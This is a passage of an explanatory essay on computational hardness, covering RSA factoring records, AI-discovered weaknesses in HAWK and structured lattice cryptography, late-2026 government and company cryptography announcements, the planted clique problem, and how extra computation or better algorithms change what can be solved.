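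By the formula, factoring RSA-896 should have taken about 18,000 core-years on the 2020 team's processors. Weis needed 30 GPU-years, so each graphics processor did the work of roughly 600 of those cores. The gain came from the hardware and from software that Claude adapted to it. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Weis wrote that the project did not make the sieve itself meaningfully faster or affect the security of 2,048-bit keys.

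He added that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with a data centre full of graphics processors. The table's figures support this. Such a key needs about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which the 2,048 processors he had at peak could finish in a little over five months. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, also puts the work for a 2,048-bit key at 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times that for RSA-896.

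A better algorithm can make a problem feasible when better hardware can't. Switching from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve cuts the estimated work of breaking a 2,048-bit key by a factor of about 800 million. In 1994 Peter Shor found an even better method, which factors in polynomial time on a *quantum computer*, a machine that stores data in quantum states called qubits. Nobody has built one that can break a 2,048-bit key. *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits would be enough, and lists 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with Shor's method.

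### HAWK

Because of Shor's algorithm, the US standards agency NIST has been looking for replacements for RSA that should withstand quantum computers. One candidate was HAWK, a scheme for *digital signatures*, which let anyone check who sent a message and whether it was altered. HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. Key strength is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits reduces the work from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to 2 × 10¹⁹. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication. No one had deployed it, so the discovery exposed no messages.

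### The lattice result

NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is to find hundreds of small secret numbers from as many equations, each with a small random error. As in RSA, the arithmetic uses remainders. The elimination method taught in school would solve the equations quickly if they had no errors, but each round combines and enlarges the errors until they hide the answer. The equations still determine the secret numbers in practice, because hardly any other set of small numbers would fit them all.

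To keep keys short, the two standards use *structured* lattices, in which one row of 256 coefficients generates a block of equations by a fixed pattern of shifts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its verdict the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time for a fixed number of blocks as n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each block. This is far below exponential and only somewhat above polynomial.

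The algorithm is impractical at the sizes people use. If the exponent were exactly the base-2 logarithm of n, blocks of 256 would take 256⁸ steps, or 2⁶⁴. CIRG puts the actual number of quantum operations far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for even the smallest versions of the standards, which corresponds to an exponent above 125. Older attacks need far less computation but are still infeasible. Also, the new speed-up applies when the blocks grow, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding more blocks of the same size.

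Anthropic found no faster attack on any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

CIRG recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and combine them with systems based on different mathematics. It expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether they can make it practical. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. NIST has already chosen HQC, which doesn't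 use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

### The December 2026 announcements

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some current cryptography, and called this a significant threat. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They would be consistent if an attack existed but required so many resources that few organisations could carry it out, a reading that Valsorda suggests in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026).

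On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Each company had made its discoveries independently, while testing models it has not released, and they concern some of the cryptography in use on the internet. According to the statement, the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

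OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, adds that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected systems or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely.

Much of the speculation concerns *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz proposed in the mid-1980s. The private key is a number, and the public key is the point on a curve reached by adding a starting point to itself that many times. Bernstein (2025) recalls in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* that researchers have kept speeding up the family of methods that includes the number field sieve, and that Miller argued such methods were unlikely to work on elliptic curves. The best published attacks on a well-chosen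 256-bit curve take about 2¹²⁸ steps, so a 256-bit key is about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thinks that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA reported no great advance in quantum hardware. The NSA asked organisations to list their systems that use such curves. Where post-quantum signatures are not yet available, it accepts RSA keys of 3,072 bits and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will no longer trust certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys, if they use the 256-bit curve P-256. Such authorities issued about one in four unexpired web certificates, according to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*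 (2026).

These measures may have a more innocent explanation. Google gave no reason for singling out P-256, and Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, suggests that it may simply be following the NSA's guidance. As the cryptographer Adam Back pointed out, P-256 has been missing from the NSA's list of approved algorithms since 2015. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an algorithm missing from the list is not necessarily insecure. Martin also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of being weaker than its design promised, though Schneier did not know the details.

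The evidence suggests but does not confirm that 256-bit curves are affected, and it is weaker still for RSA. SMBlog takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who said his company had received a briefing, urged people to replace anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. That advice would make sense even if only the curves were weak, because a large quantum computer would break both.

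### Hardness that nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that factoring or the elliptic-curve and lattice problems used in cryptography are hard. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But proving P ≠ NP would not by itself show that these problems are hard. Theorists doubt that factoring is NP-hard, so the question of whether RSA is safe would probably remain open.

Cryptographers trust a system mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to SMBlog, but newer problems have a much shorter record. SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, had survived more than a decade of study when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. More computing power gradually weakens keys, as the factoring records show, and users can respond by choosing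 longer ones. But a shortcut like the one for SIKE can make every practical key length useless at once.

AI changes how strongly a record of failed attacks supports the claim that a system is secure. If a model can find in 60 hours what reviewers missed in two years, surviving those two years was weaker evidence than it seemed. Aaronson writes that it would be "astonishing good luck" if every current system survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed. But a system that resists such models has passed a harder test. CIRG counts Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure, and asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

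A new shortcut also works on old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later, and according to SMBlog, the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Anyone who recorded an RSA message in 2026, together with the public key, has all the data needed to read it and can wait for a faster method. A recorded message that was encrypted with a one-time pad will still be unreadable in 75 years if nobody kept the pad.

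## Planted patterns: data that contain an answer no fast method is known to find

An encrypted message is designed to be hard to read, but random variation can obscure a pattern just as well. For example, a geneticist may be looking for twenty genes that act together among ten thousand that vary independently. To learn how hard such searches are, theorists generate random data, *plant* a pattern in them, and ask how large the pattern must be before anyone can find it.

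The most studied case is *planted clique*. For example, in a network of 10,000 people, a coin toss decides whether each pair is connected. Then k people are chosen at random, and every pair among them is connected. A group whose members are all connected to each other is a *clique*, and the task is to find the planted one in the finished network. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, but a method for planted clique only has to succeed on typical networks.

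### How large the group must be

Random networks contain cliques by accident. A group of k people has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so all its coins land heads with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Multiplying this by the number of possible groups gives the average number of accidental cliques. Among 10,000 people there are about 7.6 × 10⁴⁷ groups of 15, each with 105 pairs, so about 19 quadrillion of them are cliques. If the planted group also has 15 members, every clique of 15 is equally likely to be the planted one, so the unlimited reasoner could list them all but would still have to guess which it was.

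Larger accidental cliques soon become rare. The average number of cliques of size k is less than n^k × 2^(−k(k−1)/2), which becomes tiny once k is a little above 2 log₂ n. For 10,000 people, 2 log₂ n is 26.6. There are about 10⁸⁰ groups of 27, but each has 351 pairs that must all be connected, so the chance that any of them is a clique by accident is about one in 5 × 10²⁵. It is more likely that an outsider happens to be connected to 26 of the 27 members of a planted group and could replace the last one, but this happens in only about one network in 250. The network therefore almost always determines who is in a planted group of 27.

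Checking 10⁸⁰ groups one by one is infeasible, but a search can build each group one person at a time and abandon it as soon as two members are not connected. This search visits only the cliques in the network, about 2.3 × 10²⁰ of them, which is few enough for a supercomputer to check. For a million people, the same search would visit about 10⁴⁷ cliques. For n people, its running time is n raised to a power that grows like log n, so it grows faster than any polynomial in n.

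### What the fast methods need

The simplest fast method is to count each person's connections. Among 10,000 people, most have about 5,000 connections, with a standard deviation of 50. Planting a group of 800 gives each member about 400 extra connections, or eight standard deviations, so the group consists of the 800 people with the most connections. In a group of 100, each member gains only about 50, and about 1,600 outsiders have more connections than a typical member.

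*Spectral methods* use all the connections at once. They score each pair of people +1 if the two are connected and −1 if they are not, and give each person a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. They multiply each pair's score by both people's weights and add up the results, counting each pair twice. A computer can quickly find the weights that maximize this total.

In a purely random network, the largest total is about 2√n, or 200 for 10,000 people. A planted group of k people starts to raise the largest total when k reaches about √n, or 100. Dividing the weight equally among the members gives a total of only about k, which would not reach 200 until the group had about 200 members, but the best weighting gives a larger total by also using chance connections between members and outsiders. With 150 members, the largest total is about 217, and more than half of the squared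 weight falls on the group.

In 1998 Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov showed how to find smaller groups by guessing some of the members. If two guesses are correct, all the other members are connected to both people, but only about a quarter of outsiders are. Keeping only the people connected to both leaves a network of about 2,500 that still contains the rest of the group. Since √2,500 is 50, the spectral method can now find a group about half as large as it could in the full network.

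Nobody knows two members in advance, so a program has to try random pairs. With a group of 50, both people belong to it about once in 40,000 attempts. Each halving of the group's size multiplies the running time by roughly n, so a program can find groups as small as any fixed fraction of √n in polynomial time. But getting down to 2 log₂ n takes more halvings as the network grows, so no fixed power of n limits this method's running time.

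Researchers have also developed fast methods that find smaller groups. In 2015 Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari found groups of about 0.61√n in little more time than it takes to read the network. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, reduced this to 0.33√n with a method that takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices. They noted in September that this would be nearly as fast as reading the network if the matrix multiplication exponent were 2, as many people believed, but two months later OpenAI proved that the exponent is 2.25.

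| People in the network | Group identifiable in principle from about | Spectral method, √n | Kunisky and Mao, 0.33√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 100 | 33 |
| 1 million | 40 | 1,000 | 332 |
| 1 trillion | 80 | 1 million | 332,000 |

The newest method appears to leave almost no gap for 10,000 people, although its guarantee applies only to very large networks. The gap is enormous for a trillion people.

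Group sizes thus fall into three zones. Below about 2 log₂ n, finding the group is impossible because the network does not contain enough information. Around √n and above, a polynomial-time method can find it. In between, the network determines the answer, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding it. Theorists call this middle zone a *statistical-computational gap*. The *planted clique conjecture* is that no such method exists. In the version Kunisky and Mao give, no polynomial-time method can detect or find a planted group of at most n^(1/2−ε) people, for any fixed ε above zero.

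### The same three zones in gene data

Suppose a laboratory measures the activity of 10,000 genes in a group of patients. Each gene's activity varies independently, with a variance of 1, unless a hidden factor makes 20 of them rise and fall together. With such a factor, a suitably scaled sum of those 20 genes' activity levels has a variance of 1 + θ, where θ measures the strength of the signal. Looking for such a combination is called *sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA).

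Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, calculated how strong the signal must be. With n patients and d genes, of which k may act together, the best possible test detects a signal of about √(k log d / n), ignoring constant factors. Their polynomial-time test needs about √(k² log d / n). Solving for n gives the number of patients each test requires:

- best possible test: k log d / θ²
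- fast test: k² log d / θ²

If the hidden factor doubles the variance (θ = 1), these formulas show that the best test needs about 180 patients and the fast one about 3,700. With far fewer than 180, no test is reliable. With between 180 and 3,700, the data are sufficient to determine whether the factor exists, but the best test has to examine about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of 20 genes.

Berthet and Rigollet also showed that a substantially better fast test would refute the planted clique conjecture. They turn a network into a table of gene data by treating some of the people as patients and others as genes. A gene's value in a patient is +1 if the two people are connected and −1 if not. Then, for each patient, they toss a coin to decide whether to flip the signs of all the values.

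If the network has no planted group, the table consists of independent coin tosses. If it has one, all the "genes" in the group have the same value in any "patient" who also belongs to it, so they tend to rise and fall together. A fast test that could detect a signal of √(k^1.9 / n), for example, would also detect planted groups that the conjecture says no fast method can. (The proof concerns tests that have to work for a broad family of distributions, including tables of +1s and −1s like these.)

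### Using more data to save computation

The two formulas for sparse PCA differ by a factor of k, so a laboratory looking for 20 genes can avoid the enormous search by recruiting about 20 times as many patients.

Extra data can make the search for a planted clique unnecessary. Suppose the same 30 people stay connected to one another for fourteen days, while the coin for every other pair is tossed again each day. Each of those other pairs stays connected throughout with probability 1/16,384. If a program keeps only the connections that appear on all fourteen days, outsiders have fewer than one each on average, while every member of the group has at least 29. This takes about 700 million lookups, far less work than visiting 10²⁰ cliques in a single day's network.

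Computer scientists have traditionally seen a larger dataset as more work. In *On statistics, computation and scalability*, Jordan (2013) remarks that few considered that a larger dataset might reduce computation by providing stronger evidence. Chandrasekaran and Jordan (2012), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation*, worked out such savings for a family of problems involving repeated measurements of the same unknown quantities, with random errors. Their method averages the measurements, then finds the closest answer that satisfies everything known about the quantities in advance.

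Imposing all of that prior knowledge can take a great deal of computation. A faster method imposes only part of that knowledge, which allows a larger but simpler set of answers and removes less of the noise. More measurements can make up for this. Averaging four times as many measurements halves the typical error in the average, so a method that leaves in twice as much of that error does equally well with four times the data.

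Chandrasekaran and Jordan fix the error allowed and ask how running time trades off against the number of samples. In several of their examples, increasing the data by a constant factor is enough to allow a much faster method. More data eventually stops reducing the running time, because each extra sample also takes time to read.

### Evidence that the gap is real

A proof of the planted clique conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a program could quickly find the largest clique in any network. Theorists therefore rely on indirect evidence for the conjecture.

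Some of the evidence for the conjecture comes from translations like Berthet and Rigollet's, which now connect planted clique to many statistical problems. A fast method for one of those problems, in the range where it seems hard, would give a fast method for planted clique. Statisticians' failure to find one therefore supports the conjecture, although it cannot show that none exists.

Other evidence comes from proofs that particular kinds of method fail. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys results about *low-degree polynomials*, which add up products of only a few data entries each. For example, a program can multiply the three +1 or −1 scores between every three people and add up the products, which is a polynomial of degree 3. In a random network of 10,000 people, the total is typically within about 400,000 of zero. A planted group of 200 adds 1.3 million, which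 is easy to notice, but a group of 50 adds only 19,600.

Larger patterns do not help by themselves. For a pattern connecting v people, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to (k/√n)^v. With a group of k = 50 among n = 10,000 people, each extra person in the pattern halves this ratio. Combining many patterns strengthens the signal, and Kunisky and Mao use this to handle groups smaller than √n. But if k is far below √n, every polynomial of degree about log n fails.

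Such polynomials can simulate many of the best known methods, including most spectral ones. Wein lists dozens of problems where the polynomials' limits match those of the best known fast algorithms.

The *overlap gap property* gives a different kind of evidence, which concerns searches that improve a candidate answer step by step. Suppose a program starts with a set of k people and swaps one member at a time to increase the number of connections within the set. The property holds if every good set shares either very few or very many members with the planted group. The program then has to pass through worse sets to get from one kind of good set to the other, and it may get stuck.

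For planted clique, this criterion gives the wrong limit. Wein reports that it predicts difficulty below about n^(2/3), or 464 people out of 10,000, although spectral methods work down to about 100. Allowing the search to use sets larger than the planted group lowers the prediction to √n. Some easy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, also have overlap gaps. An overlap gap can therefore show that a kind of local search fails, but it doesn't by itself show that the problem is hard.

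### Barriers that better methods crossed

Predictions based on low-degree polynomials have also been wrong. Suppose there are n = 10,000 unknown bits, and each equation gives the sum of three of them modulo 2. The task is to tell whether the right-hand sides were computed from an actual set of bits or chosen at random. Low-degree polynomials fail when there are far fewer than n^1.5, or a million, equations. But the elimination method taught in school needs only a little more than 10,000, because equations with random right-hand sides then almost certainly contradict each other.

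As in lattice cryptography, errors make elimination fail, even if only a small share of the equations is wrong. The same weakness affects the LLL algorithm, which finds short vectors in lattices and has succeeded on other problems where fast methods were predicted to fail. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins therefore conjectured that low-degree polynomials predict the limits of polynomial-time methods for problems that treat all the variables alike and still make sense when some random noise is added.

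*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved this conjecture in July, a year after a team refuted a related conjecture about slower algorithms. A simple example shows how a pattern can escape tests that look at only a few entries. Two coin tosses give two numbers, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a third number is their sum modulo 2. Any two of the three numbers look like independent coin tosses, but they always determine the remaining one.

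Mao built much larger networks with the same property. Any small enough set of connections looks completely random, so low-degree polynomials cannot detect the pattern. But his test takes part of the table of connections, adds products of existing rows as new rows, and uses elimination to check whether some columns are sums of others. It finds the pattern in about the time it takes to read the network, even after a small fixed share of the connections has been replaced with coin tosses. Mao arrived at the construction through discussions with the AI model GPT-5.6 and used GPT-6 to make the test faster.

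Mao deliberately built an algebraic structure into his networks. Planted clique has no known structure of that kind, so his result does not provide a fast method for planted clique. It does weaken the inference that when low-degree polynomials fail, all fast methods fail. Wein also notes that planted clique does not satisfy Hopkins's noise condition. Every pair in the planted group is connected, and replacing even a small share of the connections with coin tosses would destroy the clique.

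### The conjecture in late 2026

The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 have not settled the planted clique conjecture. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are much slower than the existing clique search, so they do not cast doubt on the conjecture.

In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) still treated the conjecture in November as plausible enough to build a public-key encryption system on. They assume a stronger version, which also rules out some methods slightly slower than polynomial time, but they need it only for groups of n^δ people for some fixed δ below one half. Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu have shown that the conjecture about finding the group is equivalent to the one about just detecting it.

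The system also relies on a second conjecture, about equations in which a small share of the right-hand sides are wrong, so elimination fails. Neither conjecture alone was known to be enough for public-key encryption. Hudoba based an earlier system on finding a clique in a modified random network, but a polynomial-time attack recovered its keys. Ghosal and colleagues use the standard random network, in which a fair coin toss decides each link and which researchers have studied for decades. They prove that their system is secure if both conjectures hold.

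## What extra computation buys in these problems

A computer a thousand times faster would let people do a thousand times more with some of these problems but hardly any more with others. The table compares the cases. The satisfiability rows assume a year on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. The Rule 30 row starts from about fifteen months on Wolfram's desktop computer, and the factoring row starts from the 30 GPU-years that Weis spent on RSA-896.

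| Problem and method | Within reach | With 1,000 times more computation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignment, exhaustive search | 84 variables | 94 variables | 10 variables |
| 3-SAT, best deterministic method before October 2026 | 207 variables | 231 variables | 24 variables |
| Planted clique, search through all cliques | 10,000 people | 19,000 people | 9,000 people |
| Factoring, number field sieve | 270 digits | 351 digits | 81 digits |
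| Rule 30, middle column | step 1 billion | step 31.6 billion | 30.6 billion steps |
| Weather, useful forecast | about 10 days | 11 to 12 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Molecular dynamics, first Anton | 15 microseconds a day | 15 milliseconds a day | 1,000 times as much |

Most of these figures follow from the growth rates in the earlier sections, but the one for weather is an estimate from history. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet wrote in 2015 that useful forecasts had been getting longer by about a day per decade. Over roughly the same decades, ECMWF's computers became nearly a hundred times faster every ten years. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore went with about a day and a half of extra forecast, partly due to better satellites and methods. If the two-week limit is real, later increases will add less and less.

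How much a faster computer helps depends as much on the method as on the problem. With a computer a thousand times faster, someone using trial division could factor numbers only six digits longer, because every two extra digits multiply the work by ten.

### How the gains arrive

The number field sieve factors a number by collecting billions of numerical relations and combining them at the end. Someone who stops halfway has no factors and no better guess at them than before, so extra computation helps only if it reaches the threshold that gives the whole answer. An exhaustive search for a single satisfying assignment is slightly different, because doing half the work gives a 50% chance of finding it, but an unsuccessful search still provides no part of the assignment.

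The size of the largest formula that can be solved grows with the logarithm of the computing budget. The range of weather forecasts grows in a similar way until it approaches the two-week limit, although forecasters get something useful at every stage. These *logarithmic gains* look respectable when computation is plotted in powers of ten, but poor when plotted against the money spent.

Molecular dynamics gives *proportional gains*, because a thousand times more steps cover a thousand times more simulated time. This requires a faster machine, not a thousand machines like the old one. Gains are also proportional when someone has many separate problems, each small enough to solve already. A thousand times more computation adds 81 digits to the factoring record, but it also lets an attacker factor a thousand 1,024-bit keys in the time one would have taken. A laboratory with a thousand times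 more graphics processors can predict the structures of a thousand times as many proteins.

The largest gains come suddenly, when somebody finds a shortcut. For example, splitting the column of figures into two halves doubled the number of figures for which Subset Sum could be solved. But a theoretical breakthrough can also bring a very small gain. OpenAI's October 2026 results, as Fortnow lists them, include a method for Subset Sum that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, where the old one took 2^(n/2). If the hidden constants were equal, the new method would raise the limit from 169 figures to 172, about as much as tripling the hardware would.

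### Solving a game and playing it well

Board games show both the threshold and the gradual gains, because a program can play a game well long before anyone knows the result of perfect play.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Their proof needed about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions, and as many as 200 desktop computers had worked on it for most of the time since 1989. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions on the usual eight-by-eight board. Joel Feinstein solved the six-by-six version in 1993. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa showed that the full game is also a draw, using a computer cluster and a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program.

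Yet Schaeffer's program Chinook had become world checkers champion in 1994, and in 1997 the program Logistello beat the human Othello champion six games to none. Programs could thus play better than any person 13 years before checkers was solved and 26 years before Othello was. Someone who wanted to win games rather than settle a mathematical question would have had little reason to keep working for those extra years.

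*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength in Hex depends on the computation used in training. Jones trained neural networks by having them play against themselves on boards from three by three to nine by nine. Networks trained with very little computation played no better than a program that moved at random. Beyond a certain amount, playing strength rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation, then levelled off near perfect play.

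Jones measured strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of ten to one. On the straight part of the curve, ten times more computation added about 500 points. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so a thousandfold increase is enough for a board three sizes larger. That growth is exponential, but it is much slower than the growth in the number of arrangements of stones. A nine-by-nine board has 17 more cells than an eight-by-eight board, and each cell can be empty, black or white, so the number of arrangements rises by a factor of up to 3¹⁷, or about 129 million.

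### Why a small lead can decide a contest

By Jones's figures, a Hex program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three, and about 96 per cent of 25-game matches. The gain in rating is logarithmic in computation. With a thousand times its opponent's computation and room left to improve, the program would lead by 1,500 rating points and lose about one game in 5,600.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern does a similar calculation for chess. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. The gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in each game, and if we ignore draws, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Gwern also gives examples from outside games. A horse wins a race by a fraction of a second, and a delivery company whose profit is only a few per cent of its revenue gains a lot by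 removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes.

The amplification ends once both players are perfect. Every game of checkers between them is then a draw, and more computation helps neither. The amplification also occurs only in contests that reward being slightly better. An attacker who gets 5 per cent further than a rival towards factoring a key, but stops before finishing, gains no advantage.

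### Spending computation on better methods

All these gains come from running a known method for longer or on more data. The same computers can also be used to search for a better method, a separate investment with different odds of success. The search that found the attack on HAWK cost about 100,000 dollars and reduced the work of any later attack by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹, a larger improvement than anyone could have gained by buying hardware.

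The largest experiment of this kind so far is OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its internal model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9 per cent produced a result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation for the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service.

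Not every result was a complete solution. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. The complete solutions amount to 6 per cent of the problems tried. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between 100 and 1,000 dollars.

OpenAI's figure of three hours is an average over the results, not over all the attempts, though some accounts, including 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), give three hours for every problem tried. OpenAI's statement does not give the cost of the failures. If a failure cost as much as a success, the 4,000 attempts together would have cost between 400,000 and 4 million dollars. Each complete solution would have cost between about 1,700 and 17,000 dollars, or 17 times the figure per result. That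 would still be cheap for a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Anyone estimating the returns from such research has to watch for this kind of selection. In August OpenAI presented ten proofs and said each had cost less than 2,000 dollars. Willison (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. The choice of problems also matters. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 per cent, about five times the rate in October.

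The average also can't be used to predict what further spending would achieve. The model solved 372 problems, mostly at low cost, and the other 3,600 or so are harder for it because they are the ones it failed to solve. Some may need ten times as much computation, others more than anyone will ever have. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, cost far more. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, cites press estimates of about 15 million dollars, at least 15,000 times the cost of an average October result. Computation has so far produced no progress on P versus NP. 凤凰网 reports Aaronson as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both tried their strongest internal models on it and failed. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that none of the October results brings a solution closer.

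### Hard to find and easy to check

Looking for a proof of limited length is a search problem in NP, since a program like Lean can quickly check a proposed proof. The October release therefore also tests how much worst-case hardness matters in practice. OpenAI's results include a proof that certain numbers called Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, a question that had occupied number theorists for decades. According to 凤凰网, the original proof was eight pages long, and Ben Green of Oxford later shortened it to five. With 50 possible symbols and 3,000 characters to a page, there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ five-page texts, so the model can't have found the proof by trying them one by one.

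The existence of such proofs, so hard to find and so easy to check, is weak evidence that P differs from NP, though the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took it as a strong hint. Mathematicians' failure to find a short proof shows only that the methods they tried were slow, and a model then found it with another method. The example does show that a search that looked hopeless to experts can be feasible for a solver with better guesses about where to look.

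### When the new methods pay

A better exponent does not always make a program faster. Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One of them was a method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about N log N steps for N measurements. The October method reduced the power of log N from 1 to something like 0.9999999999999. If both methods have the same constant factors, that saves about one step in three trillion for a million measurements.

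Seven weeks later, OpenAI reduced the power to about one half. If the constants are equal, a million measurements would then need a quarter or a fifth as many steps. Aaronson explains that the November paper also proves a matching lower bound for methods that combine the measurements linearly, so those methods can't achieve a smaller power.

The same happened with matrix multiplication. Before October, the exponent of the best known method was about 2.37. OpenAI's October method lowered it to 9/4, and the November lower bound showed that no method has a smaller exponent. A thousand times more computation lets someone using the school method, which takes about n³ steps, multiply matrices with ten times as many rows. With an exponent of 2.37 the factor would be 18, and with 9/4 it would be 21.5. These figures ignore the constants, which were so large in the earlier record-holding methods that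 nobody used those methods. Further research could still reduce the constants, but not the exponent.

OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming on the same day as that lower bound. Linear programming is the calculation behind the fractional solutions in the travelling salesman proofs. The algorithm's number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and rules, not on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The practical gain is likely to be modest for now, because existing software already solves linear programs with millions of variables.

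The most extreme case is the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which according to Szeider does only exhaustive search on any formula small enough to fit into a computer. But these results are new, and Aaronson expects that once mathematicians understand the ideas, they will find uses the papers don't mention, some of them practical. Research on algorithms often takes a long time to become useful. Pollard's idea for the number field sieve, for example, needed years of further work before the method beat the quadratic sieve on record-sized numbers.

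### The case that hard problems limit any intelligence

If P differs from NP, no method can quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, however intelligent the mind using it. Some writers conclude that even very intelligent machines could not do much more than people can. Gwern sets out the arguments of two of them.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, suspects that designing intelligent machines is hard in the same way as simulating molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet molecules are still hard to simulate because the work grows so steeply with the number of atoms. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 per cent of the machine's own level.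 On this view, progress through machines designing better machines would soon stall.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

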